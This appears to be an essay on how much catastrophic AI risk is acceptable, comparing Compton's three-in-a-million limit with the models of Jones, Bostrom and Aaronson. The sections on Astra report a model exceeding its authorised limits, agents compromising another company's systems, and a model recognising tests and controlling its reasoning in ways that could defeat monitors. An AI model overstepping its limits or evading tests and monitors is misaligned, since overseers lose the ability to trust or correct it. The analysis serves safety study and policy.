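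The phrases show the direction of change but not necessarily its size. If each of four successive models doubled the risk, it would end up sixteen times as high, yet Anthropic could truthfully have called every one of them "very low, but higher than before". Zvi argues that the real risk is rising because models are gaining abilities faster than researchers are improving alignment, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. The change to "low" is informative because Anthropic apparently thought, and publicly acknowledged, that the old phrase no longer fitted a model it was about to sell.

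It is hard to say more than that, because Anthropic has used "low" for different things. In May, Anthropic (2026) described the catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 as low, after assessing weapons and automated research as well as misalignment. By September it was using the word for misalignment risk alone. The total risk may have grown, or "low" may cover a wide range.

The report on Opus 4.6 partly shows what supports such a rating. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's behaviour. The belief about deception matters most, because audits are much less useful if a model can deceive its testers. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests this belief will become harder to defend.

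Anthropic also relies on its assessments of earlier models. In July, it noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

The pilot report shows how outsiders can check a verbal rating. METR and an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report, including the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. They could therefore judge the argument for the rating, while the outside testers of Astra mostly judged the model.

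### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

At least one company will give up a planned release because of alignment tests, even when no law or regulator forces it to. OpenAI evidently didn't require a perfect result, since it had released the first Astra despite its 34 flags. Its limit lies somewhere between the two models, in either the number of failures or their seriousness, but the public can't tell where. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public record on a shelved model is much thinner. That is unfortunate, because a refusal would reveal more about a company's limit than an approval does.

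A model can take unauthorised actions during internal development, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra*, so cancelling its release doesn't end that danger. For the first Astra, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its use of software tools, and required alignment tests before employees could use it widely. If a model fails alignment tests, decisions about training it and using it internally probably matter more than its release date.

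### A safety case before training

OpenAI had already made decisions of that kind in August. After its AI agents compromised another company's systems during a test, it paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results, for longer. These runs were for future versions of Astra. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the largest one after introducing new safety and security requirements. It described the requirements only in general terms and did not mention any outside review of the restart.

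In September OpenAI published a proposal, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which would make a safety case a condition for starting a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. It used "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", but did not specify how much risk is unacceptable.

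A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release, because the model does not exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, a forecast of the new model's abilities, and the strength of the barriers around it. Suppose OpenAI had written one for Astra that relied on reading the model's reasoning, with Sol as evidence that this worked. When OpenAI tested whether the models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, Sol succeeded 16 per cent of the time and Astra 61 per cent, for reasoning of similar length. The argument would have been much weaker by the end of the run than at the start. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which it had not seen in previous models. A safety case written before training would therefore need to specify when to retest the model during the run and which results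 would stop training.

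## The argument for accepting a risk of several per cent

A limit like Compton's takes no account of what a technology might give people, and for AI this could be a serious omission. For someone with forty years left to live, a three-in-a-million chance of immediate death costs, on average, about an hour of life:

0.000003 × 40 years ≈ 63 minutes

If going ahead gave everyone more than an hour of extra life, people would live longer on average by taking a three-in-a-million risk. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases, which would add years to people's lives. The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both worked out how much risk such benefits could justify.

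### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society deciding how long to use an AI that makes everyone 10 per cent richer each year, five times the usual American growth rate. Each year of use also carries some chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, he needs the value of a year of life. American estimates put a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

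yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

At a 1 per cent chance, the cost is 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so the society should continue. At 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent and the society should switch the AI off at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show that the decision can depend on a difference no expert could reliably detect.

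As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them and another dollar becomes worth less. The society should therefore stop running the AI when the value of a year of life reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in the first case. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, written γ, which here measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. The society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

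Jones's second model is closer to a go/no-go decision. The society takes the whole risk once, and AI may lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. Suppose γ is 2. A year at today's standard of living is then worth 6, and a year of unlimited wealth only 7, because money can improve a life only so much. Jones discounts later years by 2 per cent a year, half of it for deaths and half for remoteness in time after allowing for births. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the future is worth

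7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

The first term is the value of a future in which everyone is infinitely rich, and the second is the shortfall from it, which shrinks as incomes grow. With AI and 10 per cent growth, the total is

7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The highest acceptable risk is the one at which a gamble on the larger number is worth no more than the certainty of the smaller one:

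1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 ≈ 4.9 per cent

If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the future with AI is worth about 458 and the cutoff rises to 29 per cent.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even the lowest cutoff in this table is more than 6,000 times Compton's threshold. But if γ is 2 or 3, most of the case for taking a large risk comes from longer lives, not from wealth. Amodei's 25 per cent would be acceptable if AI doubled life expectancy, but it would be more than three times the cutoff if AI only made people richer, even infinitely rich. Jones assumed that doubling to see what would follow, and did not estimate how likely it is.

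His method also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter cutoffs.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. Such a patient may reasonably accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person.

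He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. By the same formula, one extra year would justify a risk of 2.4 per cent.

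This arithmetic is hard to fault, but it assumes that only superintelligence could deliver the benefit. If ordinary research or weaker AI could deliver the same treatments, superintelligence would add much less. Bostrom accepts this, and gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They might sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most of them would still be alive.

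### Aaronson's 2 per cent

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the "Faust parameter" in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*. He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". AI Impacts points out that a 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

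Some readers mistook the 2 per cent limit for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them the following month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but there he also estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". His estimate was therefore at his limit, and a slightly higher one would have put AI over it, at least if knowledge were the only benefit.

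Aaronson became gloomier. In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name, he wrote that governments needed to be more cautious, though he was still much less confident of doom than the book is. He did not revise his 2 per cent limit there. That limit reflected only how much he wanted answers, and people who care less about quantum gravity would presumably accept less risk to understand it.

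### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's 97 per cent applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The launch could also be delayed, as a heart patient might wait for a better surgeon, and the rest of his paper is about how long to wait. In his basic model, each year before the launch one person in 40 dies and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

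The posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best waiting times before launch. If a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year and lose the four-in-five chance of a very long life that a launch would have given them, which cancels the gain. Even if research removed 90 per cent of the risk each year, the best time to launch in this model would be when the risk was about 1 per cent, more than 3,000 times Compton's threshold.

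The death rate in this model is too high for short waits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, a third of the 2.5 per cent he assumes. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the risk of dying comes near the end of that time. If the same model uses 0.8 per cent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

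In Bostrom's more elaborate models, research can speed up once scientists have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if whoever reaches that stage first can pause despite the foreign rivals that Amodei and Hassabis worry about.

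Jones leaves delay out of his calculation, but he says it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can. His 29 per cent is therefore a limit on the risk that remains after people have done what they can to lower it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's model to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original results, and in the corrected version a pause is the better choice in some cases.

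The value that Jones's society places on life makes it willing both to gamble and to pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

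Stopping has dangers too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit a later one, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended. Aaronson cites the campaigners who obstructed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks they were certain they were saving the world, but made it more dependent on fossil fuels.

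These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show how much risk is acceptable. The nuclear example is also limited, because a country that regrets abandoning reactors can build them again, after some harm to the climate, but nobody can correct a decision that has killed everyone.

### People not yet born

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are now alive, as its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", indicates. Bostrom left an analysis that includes future generations for later work. He appears to have written in the paper's online discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct point of view. Readers can easily miss this qualification. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, introduced the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, with the words "so we should go for it", although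 Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

Counting future people changes the answer enormously. A ten-year delay would cost at most about 620 million lives at the present death rate, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, which makes a trillion future lives. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than

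620 million ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 0.06 percentage points

With the 10^17 future lives that Kent assumed, cutting the risk by about six in a billion would be enough to justify the delay. Bostrom notes that he made a similar argument in 2003, when he showed that even very long delays could be justified if they lowered the risk.

Jones includes future people but discounts their well-being. When he discounts it less and assumes infinite wealth without longer lives, his cutoffs fall to 3.1 per cent for a γ of 2 and 0.9 per cent for a γ of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. In his simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who values total well-being would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Both results assume that if humanity refuses the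 gamble now, it will never get longer lives. If it could have the same medicine a century later at a much lower risk, the gamble would gain only one century of longer lives out of a very long future.

Future people don't make waiting free, however, because something else might kill everyone in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, weighs this background danger against the danger from superintelligence, and he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be "a rational gamble for humanity". Ord's estimates imply a risk of very roughly 0.07 per cent a year from everything except AI. If safety research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, humanity's chance of surviving is greatest if it launches superintelligence when the risk has fallen to about

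0.0007 ÷ (0.105 + 0.0007) ≈ 0.7 per cent

where 0.105 is the continuous rate equivalent to losing a tenth a year. This is more than 2,000 times Compton's threshold, and it is a harder argument for his defenders to answer than Bostrom's because it gives future people full weight. Its weak point is the assumption that a successful superintelligence would end all the other dangers.

### Consent

Bostrom's patient decides about his own operation, but nobody has asked most of the people whom superintelligence might kill. Their answers would differ, since Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

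Under Jones's formula, the risk a person should accept falls as their consumption rises. If γ is 2 and AI brings 10 per cent growth, an American with average consumption should accept a risk of up to 1.7 per cent for another year of that growth. Someone with half the average should accept up to 4 per cent, and someone with ten times the average only 0.14 per cent. By this reckoning, the rich executives who run AI companies should be among the most cautious people, unless they expect to gain much more than everyone else. A benefit to the average person also does not justify imposing the risk on everyone.

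Aaronson answers the question of who gave AI companies the right by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars and the Internet. This is fair for ordinary upheavals, which people have usually had to adapt to without a vote, but none of those inventions threatened to kill everybody. A better reply is that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, since some people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. The objections to building AI and to banning it both favour a public decision over one made inside a company.

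In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether he reaches 65. Under Bostrom's model, a man of his age has more reason to hurry than a student does, but the model doesn't show that Amodei may decide for him.

### Where Kent differs

| Author | Benefits counted | Lives counted | Cost of not going ahead | Highest acceptable risk |
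|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | Only indirectly | Present, then also future | New physics | 10^-15 a year, or 10^-22 with future people |
| Jones | Wealth and longer lives | Present and future, discounted | Slower growth, more deaths | 1.9 to 29%, if γ is 2 or 3 and growth is 10% |
| Bostrom | Longer and better lives | Present only | 170,000 deaths a day | 33 to 97%, if the alternative is never |
| Aaronson | Knowledge | Not specified | Unanswered questions | About 2% |

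Kent and Jones would probably agree about the particle collider. If its discoveries were worth a billionth of everyone's future well-being, Jones's method would also give a cutoff of about one in a billion. They differ over AI mainly because its possible benefits are so much larger, and because postponing AI, unlike postponing a collider, could lead to deaths.

Compton's threshold is harder to explain in this way, since he had reason to fear that stopping would let the Nazis rule the world. If he had put the chance of that at 10 per cent, and thought that Nazi rule would halve the value of everyone's life, Bostrom's method would have allowed a risk of about 5 per cent. Compton almost certainly never did this calculation, but to arrive at three in a million instead, he would have had to regard the end of mankind as about 17,000 times worse than the deaths of the 2.3 billion people then alive.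 That is equivalent to losing about 40 trillion lives, surprisingly close to the lowest estimate of future people that AI Impacts cites, 10 trillion.

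## Holding an AI training run to three in a million

Compton may never have worked out a reason for such a low limit, but a company could still adopt it. Suppose an AI company is about to train a model more capable than any that exists, and its board has ruled that the run cannot start if the chance that it leads to everyone's death is above three in a million. The rule covers training and everything the model does until the company retires it.

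### The size of the gap

The table compares Compton's threshold with some much larger probabilities. The last column gives the expected deaths, assuming the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive.

| Probability | Example | Multiple of the threshold | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | Compton's threshold | 1 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit for AI | 33 | 830,000 |
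| 1% | Häggström's taxi jump | 3,300 | 83 million |
| 10% | Median of the 2024 survey of AI researchers | 33,000 | 830 million |
| 25% | Top of Amodei's range | 83,000 | 2.1 billion |

The death tolls for the survey and for Amodei are too high because both probabilities include disasters that people could survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 2023 description of the outcome, in which "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Even if extinction made up only a tenth of his 25 per cent, its probability would be more than 8,000 times the threshold.

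A three-in-a-million threshold allows more expected deaths now than in 1945, when it meant about 7,000, because the world's population has grown. To keep expected deaths at the 1945 level, the company would need a limit of about 0.8 in a million.

A more serious problem with the ratios is that they compare a limit for one run with estimates for a whole technology. Suppose the 10 per cent covers 200 large training runs, with the risk spread evenly and independently among them. The risk of each run is then

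1 − 0.9^(1/200) ≈ 0.053 per cent

which is about 175 times the threshold, not 33,000 times. An even spread is unlikely, though. Someone who thinks the danger starts with superintelligence would put almost no risk on most of the runs and nearly all of it on a few. The company's run is for the most capable model yet, so it probably carries more than an average share.

The board's rule also has to count the whole risk of the run, because if it counted only the marginal risk, almost any run would pass when a competitor was about to train a similar model.

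### One allowance and many runs

Compton's threshold applied to a single explosion, so it has no period attached, whereas Russell's limit of one in 100 million is for each year. A single run at Compton's threshold would use up three centuries of Russell's allowance:

(3 × 10^-6) ÷ (10^-8 per year) = 300 years

Other people have suggested both stricter and looser limits than Compton's. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price takes the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. This bound is 30 times stricter than Compton's threshold, but Price doesn't say whether an AI "flight" would be a training run, a release or a year.

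The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests that the American government could limit each company to a 1 per cent existential risk per month. At that rate, a company would reach Compton's threshold in about 13 minutes. The group concedes that its limit is "enormously high" compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. It also thinks companies might find even 1 per cent extremely difficult to achieve if AI systems were improving each other very quickly.

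The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a hazard of 1 per cent a month comes to a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent within a year. Risks from separate runs add up in the same way. If 200 runs each use the full Compton allowance, the total risk is about 0.06 per cent, which is 200 times the threshold and implies 5 million expected deaths. As with the forager's mushrooms, the total would be lower if all the runs depended on the same unknown fact. If the 200 runs have to share one allowance, each gets

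(3 × 10^-6) ÷ 200 = 1.5 × 10^-8

or 1.5 in 100 million.

Sharing an allowance requires somebody to count the runs and assign each a portion, and nobody has that job. Companies are unlikely to do it by themselves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. Each laboratory considers only its own loss from the danger it adds, so with three equal competitors it ignores two thirds of the harm to the industry and all the harm to everyone else. In his illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule that serves the laboratories' joint interest cuts this to 4.1 per cent, which is still about 14,000 times Compton's threshold. These numbers depend on assumptions taken partly from the AI Futures Project, and he doesn't present them as forecasts.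 He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

If every run has its own allowance, a company could also split one large run into ten and claim ten allowances. Gan's distinction between two sources of danger suggests a partial solution. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it grows with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much more capable the new model is. A fair allowance would therefore depend on the gain in ability and the time in use, neither of which would change if a company split the run.

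### The evidence a safe run would need

Suppose the company's safety team initially puts the chance that the run would end in catastrophe at 10 per cent. The effect of new evidence is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the run were dangerous, divided by how likely it would be if the run were safe.

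A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. At three in a million, the odds are almost exactly 0.000003. To get from one to the other, the team has to shrink the odds by a factor of

0.111 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 37,000

It therefore needs evidence about 37,000 times more likely if the run is safe than if it is not. Someone who starts at 25 per cent needs a factor of about 111,000, and someone who starts at 1 per cent needs about 3,400. Someone who starts at 0.053 per cent, the figure from spreading the risk evenly, needs about 175. Two people could disagree about whether the same test results show that the run meets the threshold, only because they started with different probabilities.

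A factor of 37,000 is less daunting than it sounds. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes it one time in ten. A pass then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of ten, and passes on five such tests would cut them by a factor of 100,000.

This works only if the tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. Suppose one dangerous model in ten can recognise a test and always behaves well during one. A dangerous model then has at least a 10 per cent chance of passing any number of tests, so the tests together can cut the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten. The team's estimate could not fall below about 1.1 per cent, which is more than 3,600 times the threshold. Apollo found that Astra often voiced awareness of being tested, which makes this possibility difficult to dismiss.

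If the run really is dangerous, honest evidence won't show that it is safe, and the company will have to reduce the risk. Gan's paper on risk ceilings gives a very rough idea of how long that could take. In his scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. Going from 10 per cent to three in a million takes about 15 halvings, or roughly 44 months. But Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and his figure is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. If progress were half as fast, the wait would be more than seven years.

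### A million trials without a failure

Engineers often show that something is reliable by trying it many times. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the limit applied earlier to Astra's replayed tasks. To bound a failure rate at three in a million, a company needs a million independent trials without a failure. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for Astra, about an eighteenth of that. A large company could presumably run a million tests, but even a million without a failure would not show that the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million.

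Tests of an AI model are not independent, because they all share the model's training and flaws and often use similar questions. If the model has a dangerous tendency that appears only when it has real power, a million ordinary tasks could all fail to reveal it because none of them gives the model that power.

The tests can also check only for things that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a refusal to shut down. Testing for the catastrophe itself would mean giving the model the opportunity to kill everyone and waiting to see whether it did. The AI Futures Project argues that risk assessment has to look forward, because learning from failures doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible.

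The testers also have to think of a disaster before they can test for it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, many of which nobody has anticipated. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and damage, as insurance underwriters do. This would probably uncover some neglected dangers, but it can't show how many remain.

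Past training runs are closer to real trials, but there are too few of them. If 200 runs had ended without catastrophe, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the risk of each, which is 5,000 times the threshold. That bound would apply to the next run only if it resembled the earlier ones. A clean record is also weaker evidence when a catastrophe would have killed everyone who could record it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe how Tegmark and Bostrom found this flaw in the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider. Anyone who looks back at the Earth's history will find that it has survived, however common such disasters are, because nobody is left to look back on a destroyed planet.

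Feakins and colleagues write that aeroplanes are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not because they don't crash in testing. Engineers can use the properties of the metal to predict how a wing will bend. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave, so they depend more heavily on tests, even though their tests are less informative.

### Whose number, and compared with what

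The imagined company's board chose the limit, and many experts would dislike that arrangement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 about various kinds of limits. The participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set limits alone, and that companies should publicly disclose when they exceed one. They also thought that companies might underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. The authors caution that asking about thresholds in such detail may have suggested that thresholds were desirable.

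The board at least set its threshold before anyone had estimated the risk of this run, and applied it to the start of training instead of waiting for release.

The board must also say whether the limit applies to the team's best estimate or to an upper bound. Suppose the team thinks the risk is probably one in a million but can't rule out one in 10,000. The run passes on the best estimate but exceeds the limit by a factor of 33 on the upper bound. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and less reversible, which favours the upper bound here. But if the upper bound is the highest risk that anyone thinks possible, the limit would forbid nearly everything, because someone can always suggest a higher one.

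A sensible compromise is to average the possibilities according to how likely each is. If the team is 90 per cent sure that the risk is one in a million and gives the other 10 per cent to one in 10,000, the average is

0.9 × 10^-6 + 0.1 × 10^-4 ≈ 11 in a million

which is nearly four times the threshold. The unlikely possibility contributes more than nine tenths of the total.

The same thing happens when experts disagree. Suppose a panel of ten assesses the run, and nine members put the risk at one in a million while the tenth puts it at 1 per cent. The average is

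(9 × 0.000001 + 0.01) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.1 per cent

or more than 300 times the threshold. The median, however, is one in a million, so by that measure the run passes. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers together and takes the tenth root, is 2.5 in a million, and the run just passes. The board could therefore approve or cancel the run by choosing a method of averaging, so it needs to choose one before it sees the estimates.

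The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of estimates by outside assessors, with the same weights for every company. If each assessor has equal weight, the pessimist in this example can block the run alone. Bringing the average down to three in a million would take about 5,000 assessors who said one in a million. Giving her this much influence over the majority is reasonable if each assessor is equally likely to be right, because there is then a one-in-ten chance that the risk really is 1 per cent. But a company could get its run approved by keeping her off the panel, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on assessors.

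The average estimate from a panel that reflected the whole field would be far above the threshold. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of AI researchers gave a probability of 25 per cent or more, so the average would be above 6 per cent even if all the others had said zero. The question was about AI in general, not one run, but a 6 per cent risk spread evenly over 200 runs would still put each run about 100 times over the limit.

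### A firm conclusion in place of a number

In *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled the condition that nobody should make the bombs unless the theorists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. This condition included no numerical probability. The 2025 letter on superintelligence similarly calls for a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe.

Nobody has to invent a probability to meet such a demand, and it directs attention to the argument for safety. But people can reach a firm conclusion and be wrong. As with the collider, the chance of a mistake in the argument can be greater than any risk the argument allows.

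Suppose experts firmly conclude that the company's run is safe, and the risk is zero if they are right. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in their argument, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the risk is one in 10,000, or about 33 times the threshold. To meet the threshold, the chance of a flaw would have to be at most three in 100,000.

Scientific work is rarely that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The collider at Brookhaven had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw in its safety argument. Even the bomb designers at Los Alamos overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium in their 1954 Castle Bravo test, which exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the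 four to eight they had predicted. The test contaminated part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord and colleagues recommend guarding against a flawed argument by using several independent ones. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-200 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in 40,000. If the chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent, the overall risk is 2.5 in a million, which meets the threshold. For an AI run, one argument might be that the model lacks the ability to do catastrophic harm, and another that the company's monitors would catch it trying. But a model that was good at deceiving people could hide its abilities and fool the monitors too, in which case both arguments would fail.

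The company could require a written argument that outside experts accept, and then ask those experts how likely the argument is to be wrong. Their estimate could help expose a risk as high as one in 1,000 behind a firm conclusion, and requiring the argument could help prevent them from guessing a number to fit the rule.

Even below the limit, the company would still have a duty to add precautions. Feakins and colleagues observe that in an ordinary safety assessment, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity seem infinite. They say that the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable offers a way out. In the imagined run, cutting the risk from two in a million to one in a million would save 8,300 expected lives. American estimates value a life at $10 million, so under that principle the company should be willing to spend up to $83 billion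 on the improvement, probably more than the run itself would cost.

### Calculated and guessed probabilities

The obvious objection to these sums is that they mix two kinds of number. Three in a million comes from nuclear physics, where people calculate risks, while a p(doom) is an opinion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom). Dividing one by the other may give a ratio that looks much more meaningful than it is.

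Compton's threshold was a limit he chose, not a figure anyone calculated. A decision-maker has to compare a limit with the best available estimate, however people arrived at that estimate.

Price also argues that the difference between objective and guessed probabilities is one of degree. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100. Neither group had large trials to draw on. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been 0.025 per cent at the managers' figure and 22 per cent at the engineers'. The engineers' rough judgement was far better than the official number, and people would have been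 wise to compare it with the limit before the launch.

Relying on a very small calculated probability also requires a guess about how likely the calculation is to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises this problem about the physicist Michelangelo Mangano's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was below 10^-40.

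Price also considers the worry that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming it might destroy the world. He accepts this as a reasonable point in general but says it is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities experts state are far from tiny.

Part of the objection still holds. When Karger and colleagues reworded their question, people's probabilities of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million, which is more than the gap between 25 per cent and Compton's threshold. That is a good reason not to treat 33,000 as a measurement. It doesn't help the imagined company, though, because the board requires it to show that the risk is below three in a million, and it can't show that with an estimate that can change by a factor of a million.
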